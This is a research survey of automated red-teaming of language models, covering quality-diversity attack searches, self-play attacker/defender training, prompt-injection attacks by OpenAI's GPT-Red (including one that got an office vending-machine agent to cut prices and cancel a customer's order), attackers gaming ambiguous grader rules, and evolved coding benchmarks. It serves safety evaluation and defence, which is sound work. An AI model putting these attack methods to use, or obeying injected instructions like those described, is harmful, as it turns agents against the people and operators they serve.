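In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) replaced the general-purpose generator with four small models that learn to attack. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 kinds of harm and 11 attack styles. Each attacker is assigned some of the styles, and the program periodically reassigns them according to which styles each attacker produces most.

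In training, the program asks an attacker for a prompt x with harm c and style s, sends it to the target, and averages this reward over the target's responses y:

reward = P(harm is c | x, y) × P(style is s | x) × P(y is unsafe)

Suppose a prompt almost always works, with probabilities of 0.8 for the harm and 0.9 for an unsafe response. If a classifier gives the requested style a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.65. If the attacker has reverted to its usual style and the requested one gets only 0.1, the reward is 0.07. The attacker therefore gets little reward for repeating one reliable style when a different one is requested.

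Classifiers also decide where each finished prompt belongs, which supplies the check on labels that Rainbow Teaming lacks. Wang and colleagues reran Rainbow Teaming and sorted its prompts in the same way:

| Target | Coverage, Rainbow Teaming | Coverage, trained attackers | Mean score per filled cell, Rainbow Teaming | Mean score per filled cell, trained attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
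| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 96% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 98% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 98% | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The last two columns divide the reported QD-score by the number of filled cells. On Qwen, the trained attackers lead almost entirely because they fill more cells. Coverage counts any prompt of the right kind, even if it doesn't cause a failure, so 98% coverage doesn't mean that 98% of the cells contain one.

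Rainbow Teaming's low coverage suggests that many of its prompts don't match their style labels. The harm labels are better supported, because in the original study a prompt counted only if Llama Guard classified the response as violating the prompt's assigned category. Even so, the comparison with the trained attackers was uneven. Rainbow Teaming started from raw benchmark prompts, which covered 11% to 13% of the grid. The trained attackers first learned from prompts that another attack method had already improved, and these covered 32% to 37%. After supervised training and before any reinforcement learning, an attacker already covered 75% to 83%.

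To test whether the result depended on one classifier, Wang and colleagues had a newer open model relabel the styles. The QD-scores fell by 2% to 10%, and the trained attackers still led the two other trained methods by a wide margin. This is a useful check on the axes, but it doesn't test the success scores, which were still the original ones from Llama Guard.

The three targets in the table date from 2024. Wang and colleagues also tried the prompts evolved for Gemma 2 on newer models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, and the prompts from their method did better than those from the other methods. They did not run a new search against the newer models.

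### Species in place of a grid

All these methods need someone to choose the axes. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, avoid this by letting the prompts form groups, or species, during the search. Their program, ToxSearch-S, measures the distance between two prompts as

distance = 0.7 × (difference in meaning) + 0.3 × (difference in the grader's scores)

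The grader is Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity and seven related properties. Each species has a leader, its highest-scoring prompt, and a new prompt joins if its distance from the leader is below 0.25. If the difference in meaning is 0.3 and the difference in scores is 0.1, the distance is 0.24 and the prompt joins. If both differences are 0.3, the prompt goes into a reserve, where it may start a new species. The search stops breeding from a species that hasn't improved for seven generations.

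Over five runs, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without species, though the paper elsewhere gives a maximum of 1.0. Only the extreme scores improved. The 95th percentile was practically the same, at 0.30 with species and 0.31 without. The only model tested was Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024 that also wrote the prompts, and the search was not compared with a MAP-Elites grid.

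Toxicity is also a narrow measure of harm. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manifold of Failure* that a toxicity classifier easily overlooks harmful content written in a neutral or technical tone. When they guided a search with such a classifier instead of judges covering ten kinds of harm, the number of failing cells on Llama 3 8B dropped from 370 to 288.

Even when species form by themselves, someone still has to define the distance between prompts. In a follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), Shelar and Desell combined two measures of distance with two rules for forming species and ran each combination ten times. One measure compares the prompts' meanings, and the other uses a model to judge whether each prompt implies the other. One rule groups prompts around a leader, and the other links neighbours into chains,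 so two very different prompts can share a species if enough intermediate ones connect them.

Chains built on implication produced a few big species with mixed topics, and most of the high-scoring prompts were variants of a few starting topics. Yet this combination tied for the best median score. The top prompts became less varied in all four combinations, despite an explicit mechanism for diversity. Having more species didn't reliably prevent this, and it couldn't be detected from the score or the number of species.

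### Different models, different weaknesses

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used an archive to compare models from four developers. The archive is a grid of six strategies, six text encodings and six lengths, and the search filled 36 of its 216 cells. GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable to hypothetical framing and imitation dialogues with encoded text. Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with encoded direct requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never clearly complied. Devstral, a small coding model without dedicated safety training, complied under every strategy.

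The profiles are plausible but rough. The grader checked replies against a list of refusal phrases, and a manual check of 50 responses found that it had misgraded about 12%. Every prompt contained the same placeholder, a general request for something harmful, so a compliant reply might not have contained anything dangerous. Claude's replies nearly all received the same middling score, so the search had no basis for selection, though a finer grader might have separated them. Mitra ran the tests in January 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released successors to the tested models.

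Mitra then used a better grader on four generations of one family, Google's Gemma, in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026). Here an attack succeeds if a judging model, Llama 3.1 8B, finds that the target didn't refuse and that its response was harmful. The first version of the paper had counted everything short of a refusal, and the correction made a large difference:

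| Target | Harmful response | Any response except a refusal | Harmful response to the original requests, without a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 33.9% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 in every run, although three runs per model were too few for any difference to reach statistical significance. Cybercrime was the weakest category in Gemma 1 to 3 but almost disappeared as a weakness in Gemma 4, where misinformation was the main one. Some of these details vary by chance between runs. The success rate for copyright requests against Gemma 4 was 69% in one run and 3% in each of the other two, so a single archive can mislead about a model's weak points.

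Archives evolved against one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, far below most of the rates Samvelyan and colleagues found when they tried prompts on other models. A developer who reused the Gemma 3 archive on Gemma 4 would have measured a success rate of 2.4%, a fifth of what a new search found. This is a good argument for resuming the search with each new model, but part of the drop may be due to errors by the judging model. If it wrongly counted some responses as successes, those successes would also disappear when a different target gave different responses.

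All these searches run against a fixed version of the target model. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) makes the same point about Rainbow Teaming, RainbowPlus and Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, which optimise only the attacks. Each archive therefore describes one version of one model, and the Gemma results show how quickly it can go out of date.

### What a nearly full grid can hide

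Munshi and colleagues used a much finer grid, with 625 cells arranged by how indirect a prompt is and how much authority it claims. After 15,000 queries, the search had filled 63% of the grid for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, and 370 cells contained failures. It filled 72% for GPT-5-Mini, from 2025, but found no failures. A shorter search found about 85 cells with failures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was new at the time, so the method could find failures in at least some recent models.

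An empty cell in the maps may be one that the search never reached or one where the target refused outright, because a prompt could enter an empty cell only if its harm score passed a small threshold. On GPT-5-Mini, the highest score for every method tried was exactly 0.50, and only scores above 0.50 counted as failures. This shared maximum may partly result from how the scores from the two judging models were combined.

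Even a reliable map wouldn't rule out a severe failure in the part it leaves blank. Shihab and Afrin (2026) worked out what coverage can guarantee in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, a study of models that grade steps of reasoning. Suppose a developer has repaired a share ρ of the cells, so that no failure in them is more severe than ε, and let U be the worst severity in the remaining cells after the repair. Then

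average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

worst severity ≤ the larger of ε and U

If 99 of 100 cells are repaired to a severity of 0.05 and one stays at 1, the average severity is at most about 0.06, but the worst case is as bad as before. Shihab and Afrin illustrated this on an artificial grid with known severities. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% left the worst remaining failure at 95% of the original maximum, and at 96% coverage it was still at 62%.

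The formulas require a proven limit for each repaired cell, which an archive doesn't provide in practice. It stores only the worst prompt found so far, and a cell labelled "fraud, role play" includes countless prompts that nobody has tried. The archive may also miss failures that don't correspond to any chosen axis.

### Graders that guide the search and then measure it

A large search can also fill a grid with grader errors. Suppose the target handles every prompt in a cell safely, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its responses. Among 500 candidates, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and a search that keeps the highest score would store it. A second grader with unrelated errors would reject nearly all of these false successes, but a closely related grader might accept most of them.

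| Study | Grader that guided the search | Grader behind the reported results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, comparing responses | GPT-4 and Llama Guard |
| Dang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, 1B version | Llama Guard 3, 8B version |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, 8B version | The same |
| Shelar and Desell, ToxSearch-S | Perspective API | The same |
| Mitra, four developers | List of refusal phrases | The same |
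| Mitra, Gemma | Llama 3.1 8B | The same, with 52 responses rechecked by Llama 3.1 70B |
| Munshi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same |

Rainbow Teaming, the oldest study, best separates the search from its evaluation. GPT-4 judged the results but had no part in guiding the main search, and people who labelled a sample of responses agreed with GPT-4's labels about as often as with one another's. Rainbow Teaming's 92% success rate is therefore more trustworthy than the similar or higher rates from some of its successors. In the Gemma study, the larger judging model confirmed 34 of the 46 responses that the smaller one had labelled harmful, so about a quarter of those successes are in doubt, even though both models come from the same family.

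## Experiments in which the tested model is retrained between rounds

A retrained model can do well on old tests and still fail many new ones. When Samvelyan and colleagues retrained Llama 2-chat 7B, its failure rate fell from 92% to 0.3% on older prompts, but only to 39% in a new search.

The researchers paired each training prompt with a safe refusal from the larger Llama 2-chat 70B. The 0.3% that still worked amounts to about one of the 300 held-out prompts. The model had never seen these prompts, but the same kind of search had evolved them against its old version and kept them because they worked on it. Some would probably have stopped working after almost any change to the model, and fine-tuning another copy of the old version on unrelated text would show how many.

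The new search could drop prompts that no longer worked and build on those that did, and it found a working prompt for 39 of the 100 cells. The 39% therefore applies to an attacker who adapts, while the 0.3% applies to one who replays old prompts. Neither figure measures how often the model fails in ordinary use. The 39% is also less certain, because false alarms make up a larger share of recorded failures when real failures become rarer.

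Retraining still more than halved the success rate of an adaptive search, and scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and retraining to help more. Other researchers have since replaced separate rounds with continuous training of both the generator, which they call the attacker, and the target, which they call the defender.

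### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. Their system, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to handle correctly, and the defender responds to the rewritten request. In both roles, the model can reason privately before it writes.

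A grading model, WildGuard, then classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The attacker gains points when the defender gives a harmful response or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. The attacker loses points if its rewriting turns a harmless request into a harmful one, or the reverse.

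Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, every response is safe according to the grader. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe response scores below zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better by refusing, so the game would not be at an equilibrium. The proof does not cover harmful responses that the grader misses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

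The most useful control was a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversation. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's safety training.

| Defender | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, HarmBench (disguised requests) | Harmful responses, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
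| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Trained by self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

Self-play did clearly better on WildJailbreak, slightly better on HarmBench and no better on DAN. It also led the model to refuse a few more harmless requests. As with Llama 2, the model still failed often under an adaptive attack. An automated attacker that plans over several turns succeeded 66% of the time against the self-play model, down from 76% against the original.

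Liu and colleagues also compared the self-play attacker with one trained against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks scored 17.8% higher on a measure of diversity in meaning. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, the attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time. The effective number of tactics, which is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same spread, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play. The attacker trained against a fixed defender also drifted from its task, preserving the intent of the original request only about 60% of the time.

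However, more varied attacks did not always produce a safer defender. Self-play without private reasoning gave the least varied attacks, but its 14B defender responded harmfully to 30.8% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 37.2% for the full method. On a Llama model, though, the version without reasoning refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

### Why attacks become alike

Two other studies found that attacks can become less varied even while the defender is learning. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The attackers became very effective but settled on a few ways of framing a request. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reproduced this loss of variety in three runs with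 a simpler reward.

To measure it, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Diversity retention compares the distances between attacks on the same request before and after training:

diversity retention = (average distance after training) / (average distance before training)

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as at the start. After 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender, the three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. In two of the runs, the value first rose well above 1, so someone who stopped early could have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

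Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause. In each iteration, the attacker (Qwen2.5-14B) writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, the defender (Phi-4-mini) responds, and a classifier judges whether each attack succeeded. Tava ran three versions of this loop. In the co-trained version, the defender received a small update after every second iteration. In the second, the defender never changed. The third was the same as the co-trained version, except that the attacker learned at half the speed.

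| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversity retention, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The success rates in the table come from tests against the original defender and don't measure the loss of diversity among the attacks. At iteration 8 of the co-trained arm, for 92% of the requests at least one of the eight attacks worked, and diversity was still above its starting level. By iteration 24, the attacks worked even more often but had become much more alike.

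The attacks narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen, so the defender's learning can't be the main cause of the narrowing. At iteration 24, the co-trained and frozen arms were nearly equal. Tava concludes that updating the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The updates were small, though, and stronger ones might have a different effect.

The likely cause is the reward, which depends only on success. GRPO compares the 16 attacks on one request and gives each a weight:

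weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has a reward of 1 and gets a weight of about 1.7, while each failure gets about −0.6. A success that repeats a familiar pattern gets the same weight as one that uses a new approach. A pattern that works slightly more often than the others therefore gets more positive weight in total, and the attacker writes it more often in the next iteration.

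Tava's records fit this explanation. In all 72 attacker updates from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. Late in the co-trained arm, more than 80% of the training attacks began with the same four words. But Tava did not test whether changing the reward would stop the narrowing, so the cause remains unproven.

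It is also unclear why one pattern worked better. It might exploit a weakness in the defender or a bias in the classifier that judges success. Nobody audited the classifier's decisions, and an attacker that had settled on exploiting either one would produce the same rising success and falling diversity.

Each arm was run only once, which makes the difference at iteration 12 less reliable. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet they already differed by 0.16 at the second. The co-trained arm was also unusually varied at iteration 12, where the three earlier co-trained runs had values of 0.70 to 0.76. The frozen arm was 0.40 below this co-trained arm but 0.27 below the average of all four co-trained runs.

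These results seem to contradict Self-RedTeam, where self-play kept attacks varied. Private reasoning may explain much of the difference. Self-RedTeam's attacks were least varied when the model couldn't reason first, even though both roles were learning, and Tava's attacker had no reasoning step. Self-RedTeam also used 26,000 starting requests, compared with 96 in Tava. Learning on both sides therefore seems insufficient to keep attacks varied.

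### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used self-play at a far larger scale at OpenAI. They used about as much computation as the company spends on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. One training round works as follows:

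1. The program chooses a task, a defender, a harmful goal for the attacker, and a place where an outsider could plant text.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it, and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
4. The defender continues its task with the planted text in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the original task.
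6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check in step 3 stops the attacker from winning by changing something a real outsider couldn't control. For jailbreaks, the check also rejects a prompt that already contains the forbidden information and asks only for a translation, because the response would tell the user nothing new.

The checks don't remove every invalid challenge. In one example, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, although whoever wrote the rule probably didn't mean to ban Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. Even a grader that runs code can therefore reward the wrong thing if its rule is unclear.

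In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers then trained it against many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded it for finding each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. This suggests the attacker had learned to adapt, but the paper doesn't compare diversity scores for training against one defender and against many under otherwise equal conditions.

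Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, so the attackers showed little sign of the cycling and forgetting common in coevolution. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. They removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers when it could submit only one attack. It did better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did best. This comparison measures skill at attacking given scenarios, and the researchers note that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

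GPT-Red also found failures outside simulated tests. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Because the agent took these actions, the attacks' success did not depend on a judging model's opinion.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. On held-out attacks, datasets and types of task, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every group and 89% in the best one. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. None of the human attacks from the competition succeeded, after a person corrected one misgraded result. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one class that GPT-Red had discovered, compared with 5.2% for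 GPT-5.1.

The figure of less than 4% is an average over attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying could succeed in a larger share of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, for example, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. GPT-5.6 had also learned from GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, and more like the second search against Llama 2.

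### Three ways to keep attacks varied

Rewarding diversity is an obvious remedy for narrowing, but the reward has to measure the right kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that preserve randomness in the attacker's word choice. One improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the wording varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, but did not test this. Earlier work by Beutel and colleagues, which they cite, rewarded attacks for differing in meaning and produced attacks that were both effective and varied, but the defender in that work was fixed.

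In Tava's results, the attacks on a given request became closer in meaning during training, although they shared as few three-word sequences at the end as at the start. A filter that compares wording, like the one in Rainbow Teaming, could miss this kind of narrowing.

Training an attacker against a population of defenders can encourage varied attacks without a definition of diversity. If the defenders have different weaknesses, the attacker has to learn several approaches to beat them all. If they all come from the same developer and share a weakness, the attacker can still keep exploiting that weakness. GPT-Red's results support using a population, but they come from preliminary runs.

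An archive preserves variety by making attacks compete only with similar ones. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) is the most direct test of an archive in self-play. Its attackers are short programs that try to obtain a secret password from a language model, and its defenders are programs that guard the password. Only the exact password counts as a success, so the grader has little room for error.

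The archive uses a language model instead of a grid to decide whether a new program is really different from its nearest neighbours. If it is, the archive adds the program. Otherwise, the archive keeps only the better of the new program and the most similar stored one. The experiment compared this method with an archive that rewards only novelty, with repeated improvement of a single program, and with writing new programs without any feedback. Each method produced 300 attackers, and the table shows the median success rate over four runs against the five harder defences.

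| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive, novelty and success | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Archive, novelty only | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| One program, improved repeatedly | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| No feedback | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The archive helped most at level 6, but feedback made a far bigger difference than the archive. No method beat level 7, which combines the guards from levels 3 to 6. The archive held attackers that could beat each guard separately, but the generator failed to combine their tricks in one program.

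Dharna and colleagues then let the system write new defenders, which also had to answer harmless questions correctly. Within ten iterations, the new defenders stopped all 18 of the strong attackers chosen for the test, even when the method without feedback was used. The researchers infer that automated self-play would probably fix weaknesses as soon as it found them. But the 18 attackers were a fixed set from the earlier search, so this result resembles the 0.3% for Llama 2. A fresh search against the new defenders could give a much worse result.

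In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) combined an archive with a growing list of opponents. They evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, MAP-Elites uses a language model to alter programs and searches for one that can beat all previous champions. The best program becomes the next champion.

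Kumar and colleagues tested the evolved programs on 294 programs written by people, which the search had never used as a group of opponents. After a single round, the evolved programs together beat or tied with 283 of them, but any one program beat only about 28%. Over more rounds, individual programs became more general, and independent runs produced programs that behaved more and more alike.

This may be progress for players of the game, who need one good general strategy, but it would make a test suite worse, because similar challenges test fewer weaknesses. MAP-Elites kept variety within each round, but only one champion continued to the next. A developer who wants varied tests would have to keep the whole archive from each round, not just the most effective challenge.

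None of these studies compares all three remedies on the same models with the same amount of computation. The remedies could also work together. For example, an archive search could run against several defenders and sort the attacks by strategy instead of wording.

### Keeping training and test challenges apart

Prompts used for training can't also serve as the test, because the model may have learned to refuse those prompts without learning to recognise the same danger in a different form. Archives make this worse because their prompts descend from one another. If a developer split an archive at random, a prompt could end up in the training set and its slightly altered offspring in the test set.

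The studies kept different things separate:

| Study | Used for training | Kept for testing | What the two still share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 12 archives | 3 archives | Search method, categories and original target |
| Liu and colleagues | 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak | Published benchmarks and three automated attackers | One benchmark also comes from WildJailbreak |
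| Tava, earlier study | Requests from a set of 286 | 208 other requests and 172 from HarmBench | The 208 come from the same benchmark as the training requests |
| Wallace and colleagues | The weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | The stronger half, whole datasets, all coding-agent tasks, and human attacks | GPT-Red wrote many of the training and test attacks |

Samvelyan and colleagues avoided the problem of related prompts by holding out whole archives. Wallace and colleagues went further by excluding all coding-agent tasks from the prompt-injection training, which let them test whether resistance learned in one kind of work carried over to another. Their split by strength is also stricter than a random one, because the test attacks were harder than those in training.

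Tava kept a separate set of 26 requests for measuring progress during training, and all the diversity figures come from this set. In the earlier study, these measurements and the budget influenced the decision to stop the run. This makes the set less suitable as a final test, because stopping after a striking result can exaggerate the effect. Tava has not yet scored the reserved test requests.

The grader needs the same separation. A defender trained with one grader can learn to write responses that this grader accepts, even if some are still harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore used other graders for the automated attackers, with a HarmBench classifier for two of them and GPT-4o for the third. Self-play lowered the success rate of all three attackers on every model the team tested this way. The team also trained a copy of the 7B model with a different grader, Qwen3Guard. This copy did better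 than the one trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 safety measures, including some that WildGuard scored. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from one grader's errors.

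## Coding and computer-use benchmarks evolved against current models

A verifier can grade coding and computer-use tasks, but it still marks the model as failing when the task itself is defective. Much of the work in these systems therefore goes into making sound tasks, usually by altering ones from benchmarks that models have nearly solved.

### BenchEvolver starts from the solution

*BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that evolves programming problems, mostly from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Each problem has a statement, a reference solution (a program that solves it) and hidden tests. If a generator writes the statement first, it may describe a problem that has no clear answer or that its own solution gets wrong. BenchEvolver works in the opposite order:

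1. Start from a problem that the target models nearly always solve.
2. Rewrite the reference solution so that the old method is no longer enough.
3. Write a statement and tests to fit the new solution, and run the solution to get the correct outputs.
4. Have a model write a slow but simple solver from the statement alone, and have a model work out the example outputs from the statement alone. If these disagree with the reference solution, repair the problem. Reject it if three repairs don't help.
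5. Give each target model four attempts. Accept the problem only if it is clearly harder for them than the original and no easier than its parent. A judging model also rejects problems that are hard only because of unclear wording or contrived cases.
6. Record the result, and use the latest accepted problem as the next parent.

The generator keeps a local memory for each original problem, which holds earlier attempts, the reasons for rejections and the target models' typical mistakes. It also keeps a global memory of ideas that have already worked for any problem. An idea in the global memory must add more difficulty to be accepted again.

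One original problem is to count the lists that have the same differences between neighboring entries as a given list, with each entry inside set limits. Every such list is the given one shifted by a fixed amount, and the allowed shifts form one unbroken range, so the count is easy. BenchEvolver replaced subtraction with XOR, which compares the binary digits of two numbers, and this can leave gaps in the allowed values. For example, if a number's XOR with 2 must be 1 or 2, the number can be 0 or 3 but nothing in between. A solver therefore has to work through the binary digits.

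The researchers compared the full method with two simpler versions on 65 problems, with GPT-5.4-mini as the generator each time:

| Version | Original problems with at least one accepted descendant |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 45 of 65 |
| No memory | 37 of 65 |
| Statement written first | 29 of 65 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the advantage over writing the statement first, but it could explain the eight extra problems from memory. The version without memory also made each alteration independently, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of remembering failures from the value of building on accepted problems. The choice of generator mattered about as much, with Gemini-3-Flash succeeding on 48 of the 65 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36. A reviewing model judged roughly 90% or more of the full method's accepted problems valid.

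Six expert competitive programmers reviewed 207 evolved problems and their 72 originals without knowing which were which. They found 30 kinds of algorithm in the evolved problems and 19 in the originals, though having nearly three times as many problems would raise the count anyway. 95.6% of the lineages added at least one kind of algorithm that their original lacked, which is better evidence of variety. The median difficulty rose from 1125 to 2100 on the rating scale of the contest site Codeforces.

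The researchers built a new benchmark from 57 hard LiveCodeBench problems that GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro nearly always solved. They got 55 evolved problems from 43 of these. On average, eight models solved 87.0% of the 43 originals and 45.7% of the evolved problems. For medium problems, which were evolved against GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, the average fell from 96.5% to 69.6%.

### Training on evolved problems

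The researchers also used the method to improve gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The model evolved 586 problems from 404 that it had solved in all five attempts. Each new problem had to lower the model's pass rate without reducing it to zero, a rule that resembles POET's minimal criterion. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 880 original problems, the 586 evolved ones, or both.

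| Test set | Before training | Originals | Evolved | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench v6, hard | 40.0% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy | 64.6% | 70.8% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Medium problems that Gemini-3-Flash evolved | 30.5% | 33.7% | 38.2% | 37.3% |

The evolved problems helped most on the last test set, which a different model had generated by the same method. On the two public sets, they added a modest 1.0 to 3.6 points over training on the originals alone, and each figure averages only two runs. Scores were also taken at the point in training where the model did best on that test set, which inflates all the trained results. The combined training set had two-thirds more problems than the originals alone, which may have helped too.

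### Why the selecting models score too low

Scores fall on an evolved benchmark partly because its problems are harder and partly because of how they were selected. BenchEvolver keeps a problem because certain models failed it, which biases those models' scores downward. Suppose models A and B each solve 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks. They both fail the same 200, and each fails another 100 that the other solves. Although the models are equally good, A scores 0% and B scores 33% on a suite made of the 300 tasks that A failed.

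Luck adds to the bias, just as it inflates the scores of elites. Retesting the model on the finished suite removes this part of the bias, but not the part that comes from the model's particular weaknesses.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models to measure how filtering a dataset with a model biases it against that model. They filtered four datasets with each model in turn, removing the items that simple classifiers could solve from that model's internal representations. Filtering with stronger models left items that were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Models usually dropped several places in the ranking on the set filtered with their own representations,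 and none rose.

The filtered sets also contained more items whose correct label people had disagreed on. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that filtering with several models at once might spread the penalty more evenly, but it wouldn't remove the disputed items, because filtering with any strong model favoured them.

Mild selection can introduce little bias. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, drops only the questions that every model in a pool answers correctly. Its developers repeatedly selected questions with six models and tested a seventh. Models of middling ability scored within three points of the pool's average, and the models' ranking did not change.

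BenchEvolver selects much more strongly. Its developers left Claude models out of the target panel because they scored slightly lower, and including them might have steered the search towards failures specific to Claude. The results for the hard problems allow a comparison between the two models on the panel and six others:

| Model | On the panel | Originals | Evolved | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
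| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 94.8% | 49.7% | 45.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Yes | 96.5% | 56.8% | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 97.1% | 62.3% | 34.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | No | 87.8% | 50.5% | 37.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | No | 82.0% | 43.2% | 38.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | 79.7% | 21.7% | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 83.7% | 23.2% | 60.5 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | No | 74.4% | 58.6% | 15.8 |

The panel models fell by 42.4 points on average and the others by 40.9. On the medium problems, the averages were 28.7 and 26.2. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from problems that are harder for models in general.

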